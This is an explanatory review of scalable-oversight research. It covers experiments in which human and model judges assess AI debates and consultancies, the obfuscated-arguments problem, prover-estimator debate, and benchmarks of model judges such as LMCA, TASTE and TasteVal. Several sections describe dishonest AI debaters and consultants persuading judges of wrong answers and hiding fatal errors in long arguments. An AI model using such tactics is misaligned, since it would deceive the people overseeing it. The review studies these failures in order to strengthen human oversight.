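*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters have read the story, which is about 28,000 characters long, but the judge has not. Each debater defends one of two possible answers. The judge first gives each answer a probability. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, then everyone takes turns. A debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows they come from the story. After each round, the judge can ask questions, revises the probabilities, and either continues or stops.

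The judge's score depends on the final probability:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

This rule rewards judges for reporting their actual confidence. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% has an expected score of −0.88. Reporting 95% would lower it to −1.35, because the judge would score −4.3 if the other answer were correct. The penalty for continuing stops judges from prolonging the debate until they have read nearly the whole story. On average, the human debaters revealed only 3.5% of it.

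In consultancy, a single advocate gets twice as much space as a debater and defends an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this to represent a worst case of training an AI on human approval.

### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

Irving and colleagues argued that debate will favour the truth if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every false claim, while an honest opponent may need to expose only one.

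The judge of a debate has to recognise a sound refutation and resist a false one. The judge also has to wait for the refutation. In Michael and colleagues' study, 25% of the debates that were judged wrongly had been stopped by the judge after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. Finally, the judge has to decide how far to trust a claim that nobody refutes. The claim is probably true if an honest debater would have spotted any error, but the lack of a refutation is much weaker evidence if honest debaters often miss errors.

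In the original proposal, judges were supposed to vote against any debater they caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters make mistakes too. Some misread the story, and at least one defended the correct answer with a deliberate lie.

### Judges who can't read the story

The earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw excerpts that hired writers had chosen, and some saw the story, those excerpts and an argument for each answer. The excerpts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further, and a quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

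The writers had worked independently, so none had answered another's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), allowed up to five minutes, and kept the more accurate half of 32 judges. The judges could also decline to answer. Arguments and rebuttals still didn't help, even when new scoring encouraged judges to answer only if they were at least 75% sure. In both experiments, however, judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, so a debate had less to add.

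Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. Their 19 participants took turns judging and debating, and included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story, but they used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters and another model to pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts. They collected 953 judgments on 47 questions from 21 judges.

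| Experiment | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 81% | not tested | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo advocates | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figures for Parrish and colleagues exclude questions that judges declined to answer. When judges were given the stronger encouragement to decline, their accuracy was 83% with or without arguments.

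In the two experiments with skilled advocates, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because they added consultancy months after the debates began and the participants changed over time. Khan and colleagues' result is stronger, and it held whether or not the judge could question the debaters. Allowing questions did not improve judges' accuracy, which is surprising because judges could use them to direct the debate towards whatever was still unclear.

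When judges reached the wrong verdict in a debate, the honest debater had often failed to use the available evidence well. This happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates and 67% of those in Khan and colleagues' debates. More skilled debaters might therefore help, although the dishonest debater would improve too.

Judges' probabilities can be poor even when their verdicts are fairly good. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, a judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, and the penalty for continuing accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. The consultancy judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they were so confident when wrong that they would have scored better by always saying 50%. Khan and colleagues' judges were, if anything, underconfident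 in debates. The 65% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate, which was higher than the accuracy of all verdicts together.

Experiments from this period with model judges are now mostly of historical interest. Khan and colleagues' best model judge reached 76% accuracy with debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that model judges were more accurate with debate than when answering directly if only the debaters could read the text, but results on other tasks were mixed.

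### Judges who start with an opinion

Two newer experiments used factual questions on which many people have mistaken beliefs, whereas a judge of an invented story has no reason to prefer either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued each side with access to reference sources. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and lesser-known facts about science and technology.

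| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51% | 49% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct beliefs. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics also did better with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was only five points and could be due to chance.

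The judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. They were right in 70% of debates, so they would have scored better on debates, 0.21, if they had said 70% every time.

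The rise in judges' accuracy from 41% to 58% in Carro and colleagues' study is the largest gain in the table, but it partly reflects how badly the judges started. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few people, 58% isn't clearly better than chance, and debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy has a margin of error of about 15 points. Debate seems to have corrected some misconceptions without making the judges reliably accurate.

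These judges had much less evidence to work with than the judges of the story debates. Each debate was at most 600 words long, and the instructions forbade them to look anything up. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that American research had shown that reliable supersonic flight was unachievable. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no highlighted quotation to show which debater was making things up.

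### When the dishonest expert isn't convincing

In most of these experiments, the debaters' main advantage was having read something the judge hadn't. Researchers at New York University wanted to test debaters who understood something the judge didn't. They asked people who couldn't program to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while language models argued for each answer. If the debates helped them answer correctly, it would suggest that human experts could supervise systems that understand things no human does.

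The researchers ran two small pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used GPT-4 Turbo on fairly easy problems, and the second used Claude 3 Opus on harder ones. They then abandoned the project in its original form and published a postmortem.

Consultancy was partly a check that the models in the experiment could exploit a judge's ignorance. If they could, consultants defending the wrong output should often have succeeded, but judges' accuracy was high. On easy problems, the models argued too poorly for wrong answers, and on hard ones, both the honest and the dishonest models made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed those hints and gave it a doctored record of the program's execution to defend, but it still made obvious errors. The researchers did not count the pilots as evidence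 against debate, because a judge who can already tell when an expert is lying doesn't need an opponent to expose the lie.

The same check is useful for other experiments. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 87% of consultancies when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but in only 74% when it defended the right one. Their comparison of debate and consultancy with GPT-4 is therefore of little use. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' experiment passes the check most clearly. Their figures imply that judges were right in 84% of consultancies when GPT-4o defended the right answer and in 37% when it defended the wrong one.

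### Judging one step at a time

A long argument may be too much for any one judge. Ought, a research organisation, tested whether several people could evaluate an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely that subclaim or claim was to be true. At least four judges rated every step, and the argument passed only if all its steps did.

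Passing an argument only if judges accept every step is a strict rule. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, and their errors are independent, an argument with four sound steps will pass only 66% of the time.

At its best setting, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted one of 25 false claims, but only 10 of 24 true ones. Judges who saw just the main claim did no better than chance. Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, though, and two other settings it reports gave 59% and 55%.

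Seven or eight judges rated a typical step, and the best setting effectively gave the most sceptical one a veto. Averaging the judges' estimates would have let more false claims through, because they tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false.

The judges often overlooked missing evidence, and sometimes a short rebuttal couldn't supply it. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, a reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" to insult them as immature adults. Details throughout the review showed that the characters were older, but no single short quotation did.

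### Flaws that neither side can find

The rebutter in that example knew what was wrong but lacked the space to show it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a harder problem, in which the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. In tests with human judges and debaters, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

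Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the judge understands division but no number theory. The honest debater knows from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and finding one would take far too long. The dishonest debater splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges and argues in 100 steps, one for each range, that nothing divides the number. If the number is the product of two large primes, and the ranges stop at its square root, exactly one step is false. Neither the honest debater nor the judge can search the ranges to find it, so the honest debater has to admit that any single step is 99% likely to be true.

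When nobody can point to an error in a long argument, the judge can't tell whether it is correct or flawed. If the judge accepts such arguments, the dishonest debater wins, but if the judge rejects them all, correct arguments will lose too, including any that a safety case needs.

Asking for simpler arguments doesn't always help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument a human could check step by step may be too long even for an AI to write out. Debaters can instead split a problem into smaller and smaller parts and follow only one path down to something the judge can check, but the honest debater has to know which path leads to the error. Michael and colleagues did not find that obfuscated arguments were a significant problem in their debates, though a few quotations were usually enough to settle the questions being debated.

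In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a step and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the prime number example, the estimator would give each step 99%. This implies that about one of the 100 steps is false, which is enough to defeat the argument. To win, the prover has to show that 99% is wrong for a particular step, which it can't do unless it can locate the flaw.

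A theorem about idealised debaters shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, but only under certain conditions. The main one is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the probability of the conclusion much. A long chain of reasoning can easily fail this condition. If 100 independent steps all have to hold, the conclusion is 37% likely when each step is 99% likely, but 90% likely when each is 99.9% likely. An argument is more stable if it draws on many separate pieces of evidence and would still hold without several of them. The human must also judge the last small question correctly, and the theorem can't show how often people would do that.

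### Would another judge reach the same verdict?

These experiments mostly measure accuracy, and few report agreement between judges of the same transcript as a main result. In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, judges asked questions during the debates, so each judge helped to produce a different transcript. In the single-turn experiment, three workers answered each question, and Parrish and colleagues reported how often at least two of them, or all three, were right, which still measures accuracy. Ought comes closest to measuring agreement, since it plotted every judge's estimate for every step and found that people disagreed widely about the same evidence.

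Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 judges, partly based on their level of agreement. This avoided selecting judges by accuracy, but agreement among the 21 would overstate how well ordinary judges agree.

Accuracy does set some limits on agreement. Two judges who are each right on 88 of 100 questions make 24 mistakes between them, so they must agree on at least 76 questions. Two judges who are each right on 58 could agree on all 100 or on as few as 16. Carro and colleagues' accuracy figures therefore give almost no information about how reliable their judges were.

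Pooling judges' votes raised accuracy in two experiments. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, each question had four to eight judgments under each procedure. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, close to the 99% that five such judges would reach by majority vote if their errors were independent. But with 47 questions, a difference of three percentage points is only one or two questions, and Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether pooling had cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, confidence-weighted votes were right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for individual judges after a debate. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other made practically no difference.

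Panels are much more established in competitive debating. In the British Parliamentary format, several judges usually discuss a debate and rank the four teams. DebateBench, a 2025 benchmark for language models, uses the official results of such debates as its answer key. These results are joint decisions, so they don't show how much the judges disagreed before their discussion. Debating panels also reward skill, which a judge in an AI safety debate has to discount. Organisers assign the sides, so a team that argues better deserves to win even with a weak case.

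*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an ongoing project, is testing how well people can judge debate transcripts. The researchers give the same advantage, such as a style of presentation, first to one side and then to the other, and check whether the winner changes. This method doesn't require an answer key, so it would also work for debates about AI safety.

### From hidden answers to no answers

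The most encouraging results come from debates in which the judge could trust the quotations. Of the 16 judges in Khan and colleagues' study who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The workers in Parrish and colleagues' study likewise benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from having two opponents search a text for evidence, and less from the quality of their reasoning.

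AI safety debates have some evidence of this kind, such as experimental results and records of what a model did. A debater can quote a test score accurately, but the dispute is often about whether the score is informative about the next model, which no quotation can settle. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. Michael and colleagues add that some expert knowledge comes from so many examples that the expert may be unable to justify it briefly.

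The experiments also guarantee that one debater is defending the right answer. Even so, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated 10% of the questions as completely ambiguous, and the judges had to guess which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. In a debate about whether a safety case is good enough, both sides may be wrong or may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and choosing the better debater would not settle either problem.

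Confidence is also harder to interpret without an answer key. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were 94% accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates but 74% accurate in Carro and colleagues'. The confidence scales, the selection of judges, the evidence and the topics all differed, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. Researchers can see the gap only because they knew the correct answers. Someone who reads that a judge is 80% confident in a safety case cannot tell whether that judge is more like Khan and colleagues' judges or Carro and colleagues'.

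A partial remedy would be to plant a known error in a real safety argument, have two models debate it, and give the same transcript to several judges. This would measure how much the judges agree and how often they find the error. The results would probably overestimate the judges' reliability, since a planted error may be easier to find than one a capable model has learned to hide.

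## Model judges: where they match experts and where they fail

Experts judge open-ended arguments slowly and still often disagree. AI models can rate far more texts at much lower cost, so it matters how closely their ratings match experts' ratings. Results from two benchmarks announced in August 2026 seem to conflict. The best models are getting closer to the experts on critiques, but most models do no better than guessing on research proposals.

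### The scores

Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests. The LMCA critiques make up 60% of the index. Another 20% is ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which an agent faces copies of itself or accurate predictions of its own behaviour. A score of 0 means random guessing, and the estimated ceiling was about 91. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

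To get its index score, Opus 5 would need at least 56 on the critiques (LMCA), even with perfect scores on the other two tests. The best models are close to the ceiling on DTBench but well below it on ACCoRD. If Opus 5 scored 97 on DTBench and between 60 and 90 on ACCoRD, its LMCA score was between about 60 and 70. The ceiling for LMCA is about 85, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach it in about August 2027.

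In TASTE, the proposal benchmark, a model reads two proposals and gives the probability that researchers preferred the first. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and over versions with and without the research question behind each proposal. In a variant, they asked for the model's own preference. The table shows some of the 19 models they tested.

| Model | Released | Predicting the researchers | Giving its own preference |
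|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 58% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | July 2026 | 48% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% | 45% |

Opus 5 had the best score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but was practically at chance when predicting researchers' choices between proposals. The ten models released in June and July 2026 averaged 52% on this task, the same as the nine older ones.

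### Putting the scores on one scale

An LMCA score of 65 and a TASTE score of 60% look similar, but they measure different things. As Epoch AI explains, the LMCA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so 0 means guessing. On TASTE, guessing gives 50%. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation r can be converted into the share of randomly chosen pairs that the model puts in the right order:

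share in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An LMCA score of 60 to 70 corresponds to ordering 70% to 75% of pairs correctly, and the ceiling of 85 corresponds to 82%. The conversion is rough because many LMCA ratings are close to zero, but it suggests that Opus 5 orders critiques much better than proposals. This is despite the fact that the proposal pairs in TASTE should be easier than random pairs, since Baig and colleagues kept only those with a clear gap between the researcher's scores.

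Models also do worse than experts at ranking critiques, as measured by Cooper and colleagues' weighted count of ranking mistakes. In a small evaluation from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned before answering. That is 29% of the error from guessing, compared with 4% to 14% for the experts before discussion. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different sets of critiques, but calling the model close to the experts would overstate its accuracy.

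### Is 60% better than guessing?

If 19 judges tossed a coin for each of 92 pairs, their scores would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. The best judge would typically score about 60%. The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Fable 5's result is therefore about what the best of 19 guessers would score by luck, and the ranking of the models is mostly noise.

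Coin tosses are only a rough comparison because the 92 pairs contain just 50 different proposals. Some proposals appear in ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can get many pairs wrong. Baig and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5's surprisingly good results came largely from pairs with the most common proposals and fell noticeably without them. The models also resemble one another, which would make their scores vary less than those of independent guessers.

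Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal without seeing the other. No other model clearly improved with effort in both tests. Baig and colleagues also report that Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Guessing would almost never do that well on 74 independent pairs.

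Noise can't explain the whole gap between models and researchers, though. Another researcher would match the answer key an estimated 77% of the time. An equally accurate model would rarely score as low as 60% on 92 pairs, and 19 such models would not average 52%.

The human figure comes from researchers who had discussed each proposal with a partner, while the models answered alone. After a reader pointed this out, Baig accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Before discussion, researchers' strongly confident choices matched those of other researchers only 59% of the time. A second reader objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Searching could help with some proposals, since researchers sometimes disagreed only because one of them didn't know about earlier work.

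### What the rubric and the research question contribute

The detailed rubric given to judges of critiques probably doesn't explain the gap, because the models in the main TASTE test also had one, the same rubric the researchers used. A comparison of four versions of the prompt shows that the rubric did help some of these models.

| Model | No rubric or examples | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
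| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The examples were proposals with researchers' scores and comments. They seem to have helped Kimi K3 and hurt Opus 5, although differences of a few points mean little with 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models given examples often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such a rule may predict one person's score without improving the model's judgment of proposals.

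The two rubrics also differ in what a judge needs to know. The LMCA rubric defines most scores by things a judge can assess from the text, such as the share of a position that a critique refutes. The TASTE rubric compares proposals with what a typical language model, a research fellow or a full-time researcher would suggest, so a judge needs to know what ideas fellows and researchers have and which ones their colleagues respect. Judges can learn some of this from papers, but much of it comes from working with researchers.

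Seeing the research question that the proposals answer may also make the models less accurate. Under the rubric, judges should ignore how well a proposal answers the question, but the models often didn't. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

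This bias may have badly hurt Fable 5's accuracy on those pairs. If the model got 60% of all 92 pairs right and 69% of the 74 different-question pairs, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Someone guessing at random would do that badly less than 2% of the time, but a consistent preference for the wrong feature can push a judge below chance.

But fixing this bias would barely raise the other models' scores. A gain of 17 points on 18 pairs is about three pairs, or three points on the whole benchmark. The real gain would be even smaller, because the headline scores already include the version with the question hidden. Most models would still score near 50%.

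### Proposals that a model had already approved

How Baig and colleagues made the proposals may have mattered more than how they presented them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate proposals for each research question. It also graded them over several rounds of selection and kept the best, leaving three per question in the final dataset.

The models in the benchmark were therefore comparing proposals that a similar judge had already approved. If Opus 4.6 could recognise a useless experiment or an unclear question, few proposals with those faults would have survived. The remaining differences would mostly be ones it could not detect, and it scored 45% on the benchmark. Human researchers hadn't filtered the proposals, so they could still find faults that the model had missed. Testing models and researchers on unfiltered proposals would show how much this matters. The models would probably do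 better, and they might be quite useful for removing the worst ideas from a large set.

LMCA has the opposite problem, because many of its critiques are easy to recognise as weak. Of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, 478 came from models, and these are disproportionately poor. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well "in meaningless ways", by recognising the kinds of text that tend to be good or bad. To make part of the dataset harder, they had models write many critiques, ran their best model judges on them, and added some that the judges disagreed on or wrongly rated highly.

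A judge could give ratings that correlate with experts' ratings without evaluating any arguments, just by recognising whether a model or a person wrote each critique. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models wrote half the critiques and people wrote the other half. Suppose also that experts' ratings average 0.25 for the model-written critiques and 0.55 for the human-written ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each half. A judge who gave every model-written critique a 0.25 and every human-written one a 0.55 would have a correlation of 0.51 with the experts, or an LMCA score of 51.

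Such a judge would match each group's average score exactly but could not tell which of two human-written critiques was better. Matching experts' average scores is therefore much weaker evidence than matching their rankings. A judge can even match the average while reversing the ranking. If experts score four critiques 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, both sets of scores average 0.5.

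Comparing critiques of the same position removes some of these shortcuts, since a judge can't score well just by favoring positions that tend to have better critiques. Authorship can still be a clue when a position has both human-written and model-written critiques. The 2025 version of LMCA also had relatively few positions with a good mix of strong and weak critiques, so rankings within positions are noisier than the size of the collection suggests.

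### When an experiment gives the answer

Reading more carefully can't settle some disagreements over proposals, because researchers expect different results from an experiment or value different things. A judge can usually check much of a critique against the text it attacks, but the value of a proposal depends on an experiment nobody has run and on what the result would be worth.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Sherburn defines research taste as these two skills plus the ability to pick interesting problems. The model being tested gets a fixed research problem and proposes an experiment. A separate coding model, the same for every model tested, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the tested model decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a chip for AI computing,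 or 120 hours have passed.

Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Sherburn measured each model's taste by how much compute its experiments needed to match the expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it reached the same score with about 43% of the compute. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the best expert attempts, but by an uncertain margin.

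Cooper and colleagues quote a report from the evaluation organisation METR, which found that agents' judgment was significantly worse than that of human experts, but that agents seemed exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check and they can try many approaches. The contrast between TasteVal and TASTE fits this pattern. In TasteVal, a model that starts with a bad idea can try something else after seeing a disappointing result, whereas in TASTE it has to choose between two proposals just by reading them.

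TasteVal doesn't show that models would judge proposals well with a better answer key. It leaves out the choice of problem, which is much of what the TASTE researchers disagreed about. It also has the model produce and revise its own experiments, which is a different skill from judging someone else's text. Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, so part of the contrast could come from comparing different models.

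Low scores on TASTE are hard to interpret because the answer key consists of six researchers' preferences, and two of them supplied 65 of the 92 labels. A model could score low because it has poor judgment, or because it has good judgment but different priorities from the researchers. Finding out which would require carrying out some of the proposals, and even that wouldn't settle how important the results were. For disputes about whether a technique will work, researchers could compare the models' forecasts with experimental results.

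Citations are another possible answer key for testing model judges, and may be easier to obtain. In 2025 Parv Mahajan and two colleagues built *TastyBench*, in which models read summaries of papers and predicted which would gain citations faster. The best models available were quite bad at this, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of a project's value. Human reviewers don't predict citations well either. The scores they gave papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014 had almost no relationship with the papers' later citations.

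### A good objection with the wrong target

Even on critiques, models sometimes make mistakes that a careful reader would not. In one of its largest errors on LMCA, Claude Opus 4 overrated the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument that says the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Opus 4 gave this critique a perfect 1 for correctness and 0.9 for strength, while three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength.

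The model's written reasoning shows how it went wrong. It correctly wrote that the premise describes what someone believes and is "grammatically descriptive". It then wrote that the premise hides a moral claim in the content of the belief, called this a well-known fallacy, and accepted the critique. But a person can agree that Aunt Dahlia holds a belief without sharing it, so the model's own description of the premise was enough to reject the critique.

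Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure for the models of the time, which often reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving a model some rated examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. Opus 4 dates from 2025 and later models are much better, but the example shows what a non-expert should look for. The critique resembles a famous philosophical objection, and a judge who recognises the objection may not check whether it applies to this argument.

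Longer reasoning did not reliably improve the models' judgments. In the 2025 paper, a "thinking" mode typically didn't improve performance on LMCA. In the later evaluation, Opus 4.8's ranking error fell from 0.065 when it answered directly to 0.050 when it reasoned first. The error of the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B fell from 0.108 to 0.100.

### Swapping the order

Model judges can also be sensitive to things unrelated to quality. On TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a model gives proposal A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 35% when A comes second. Its verdict then changes from A to B. With a change of this size, the order decides the verdict whenever the model's average probability for A across the two orders is between 37.5% and 62.5%, so a model without a strong preference may appear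 to have one.

Baig and colleagues averaged every model's results over both orders, which removes the direct effect of order. But the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worse, perhaps because a judge relies on position mainly when it can't distinguish the better text. If so, sensitivity to order could serve as a warning sign in cases without an answer key. Anyone can measure it by running the comparison in both orders, though a model that gives the same answer both times can still be wrong.

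Asking a slightly different question had a similar effect. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own preferences instead of predictions of the researchers' preferences, the 19 models' average score stayed at 52%. Individual scores moved by about four points on average, and Opus 5 rose by 11 points to tie for first place. Reporting only the best result from several prompts would have made Opus 5 look like a promising judge of proposals.

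### Models that agree with each other

When there is no answer key, agreement among several models is not enough reason to trust their verdict, because they may all be making the same mistakes. Developers train models on much of the same text and often with similar methods, so if one model overrates fluent but empty critiques, others probably do too. On a task with an answer key, Kohli's nine model judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

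By the same arithmetic, agreement between models could be misleading on research proposals. If two models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of pairs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli found on a different task, they agree on 71%, which is more than the researchers did even when they were strongly confident after discussion. Someone who saw 71% agreement and assumed independent errors would conclude that each model was 82% accurate. The correlation may not be the same for proposals.

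Models from different companies may share fewer errors, but this isn't guaranteed. Human experts in the same field share errors too, but researchers can ask people from other fields or with other views, whereas there are only a few families of strong models.

Disagreement between models is more informative. If a question has a right answer and two models give opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. Cooper and colleagues used disagreement to find difficult critiques for LMCA, since experts' time is better spent on cases that divide the best judges. However, this search misses cases where all the models are wrong in the same way, so it also helped to add critiques that the judges had rated highly and have a person check them.

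### Training a judge on expert ratings

If models can already evaluate arguments but don't do it by default, a few expert ratings might be enough to make them better judges. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model small enough for researchers to train themselves.

The researchers changed the LMCA prompt so that the model had to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning first. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so they could read off the probability of each digit. The rating is the average digit, weighted by these probabilities:

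rating = (0 × probability of 0) + (1 × probability of 1) + … + (9 × probability of 9)

This gives the same result every time, so nobody has to average over several runs. It also simplifies training, because LMCA has plenty of scores but few written explanations for a model to imitate.

Training only on the average digit would not distinguish a model that gave 0 and 9 a probability of 50% each from one that split its probability evenly between 4 and 5. Both average 4.5, but the first model rates a mediocre critique as either worthless or perfect. The researchers instead trained the model towards a bell curve around the expert's score. If that score corresponds to a 3, the curve gives the highest probability to 3, less to 2 and 4, and almost none to 9. This also allows for noise in the expert's ratings. They trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged.

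They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained for three passes over each training set. The trained model ranked new critiques better than the original Qwen model in all five tests. It closed about half of the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one split, they also trained a version for twelve passes. The table shows the ranking error on that split's test set. Guessing would give an error of roughly 0.17 if that set resembles the whole collection.

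| Test critiques | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Training for twelve passes halved the error in English, even though this version learned from only 262 critiques instead of 343. However, this result comes from a single split of the dataset. In the main experiment, which used three passes, training made the model worse on the Mandarin translations in two of the five tests. The researchers think they may have stopped training too early, and the twelve-pass result supports this.

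Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
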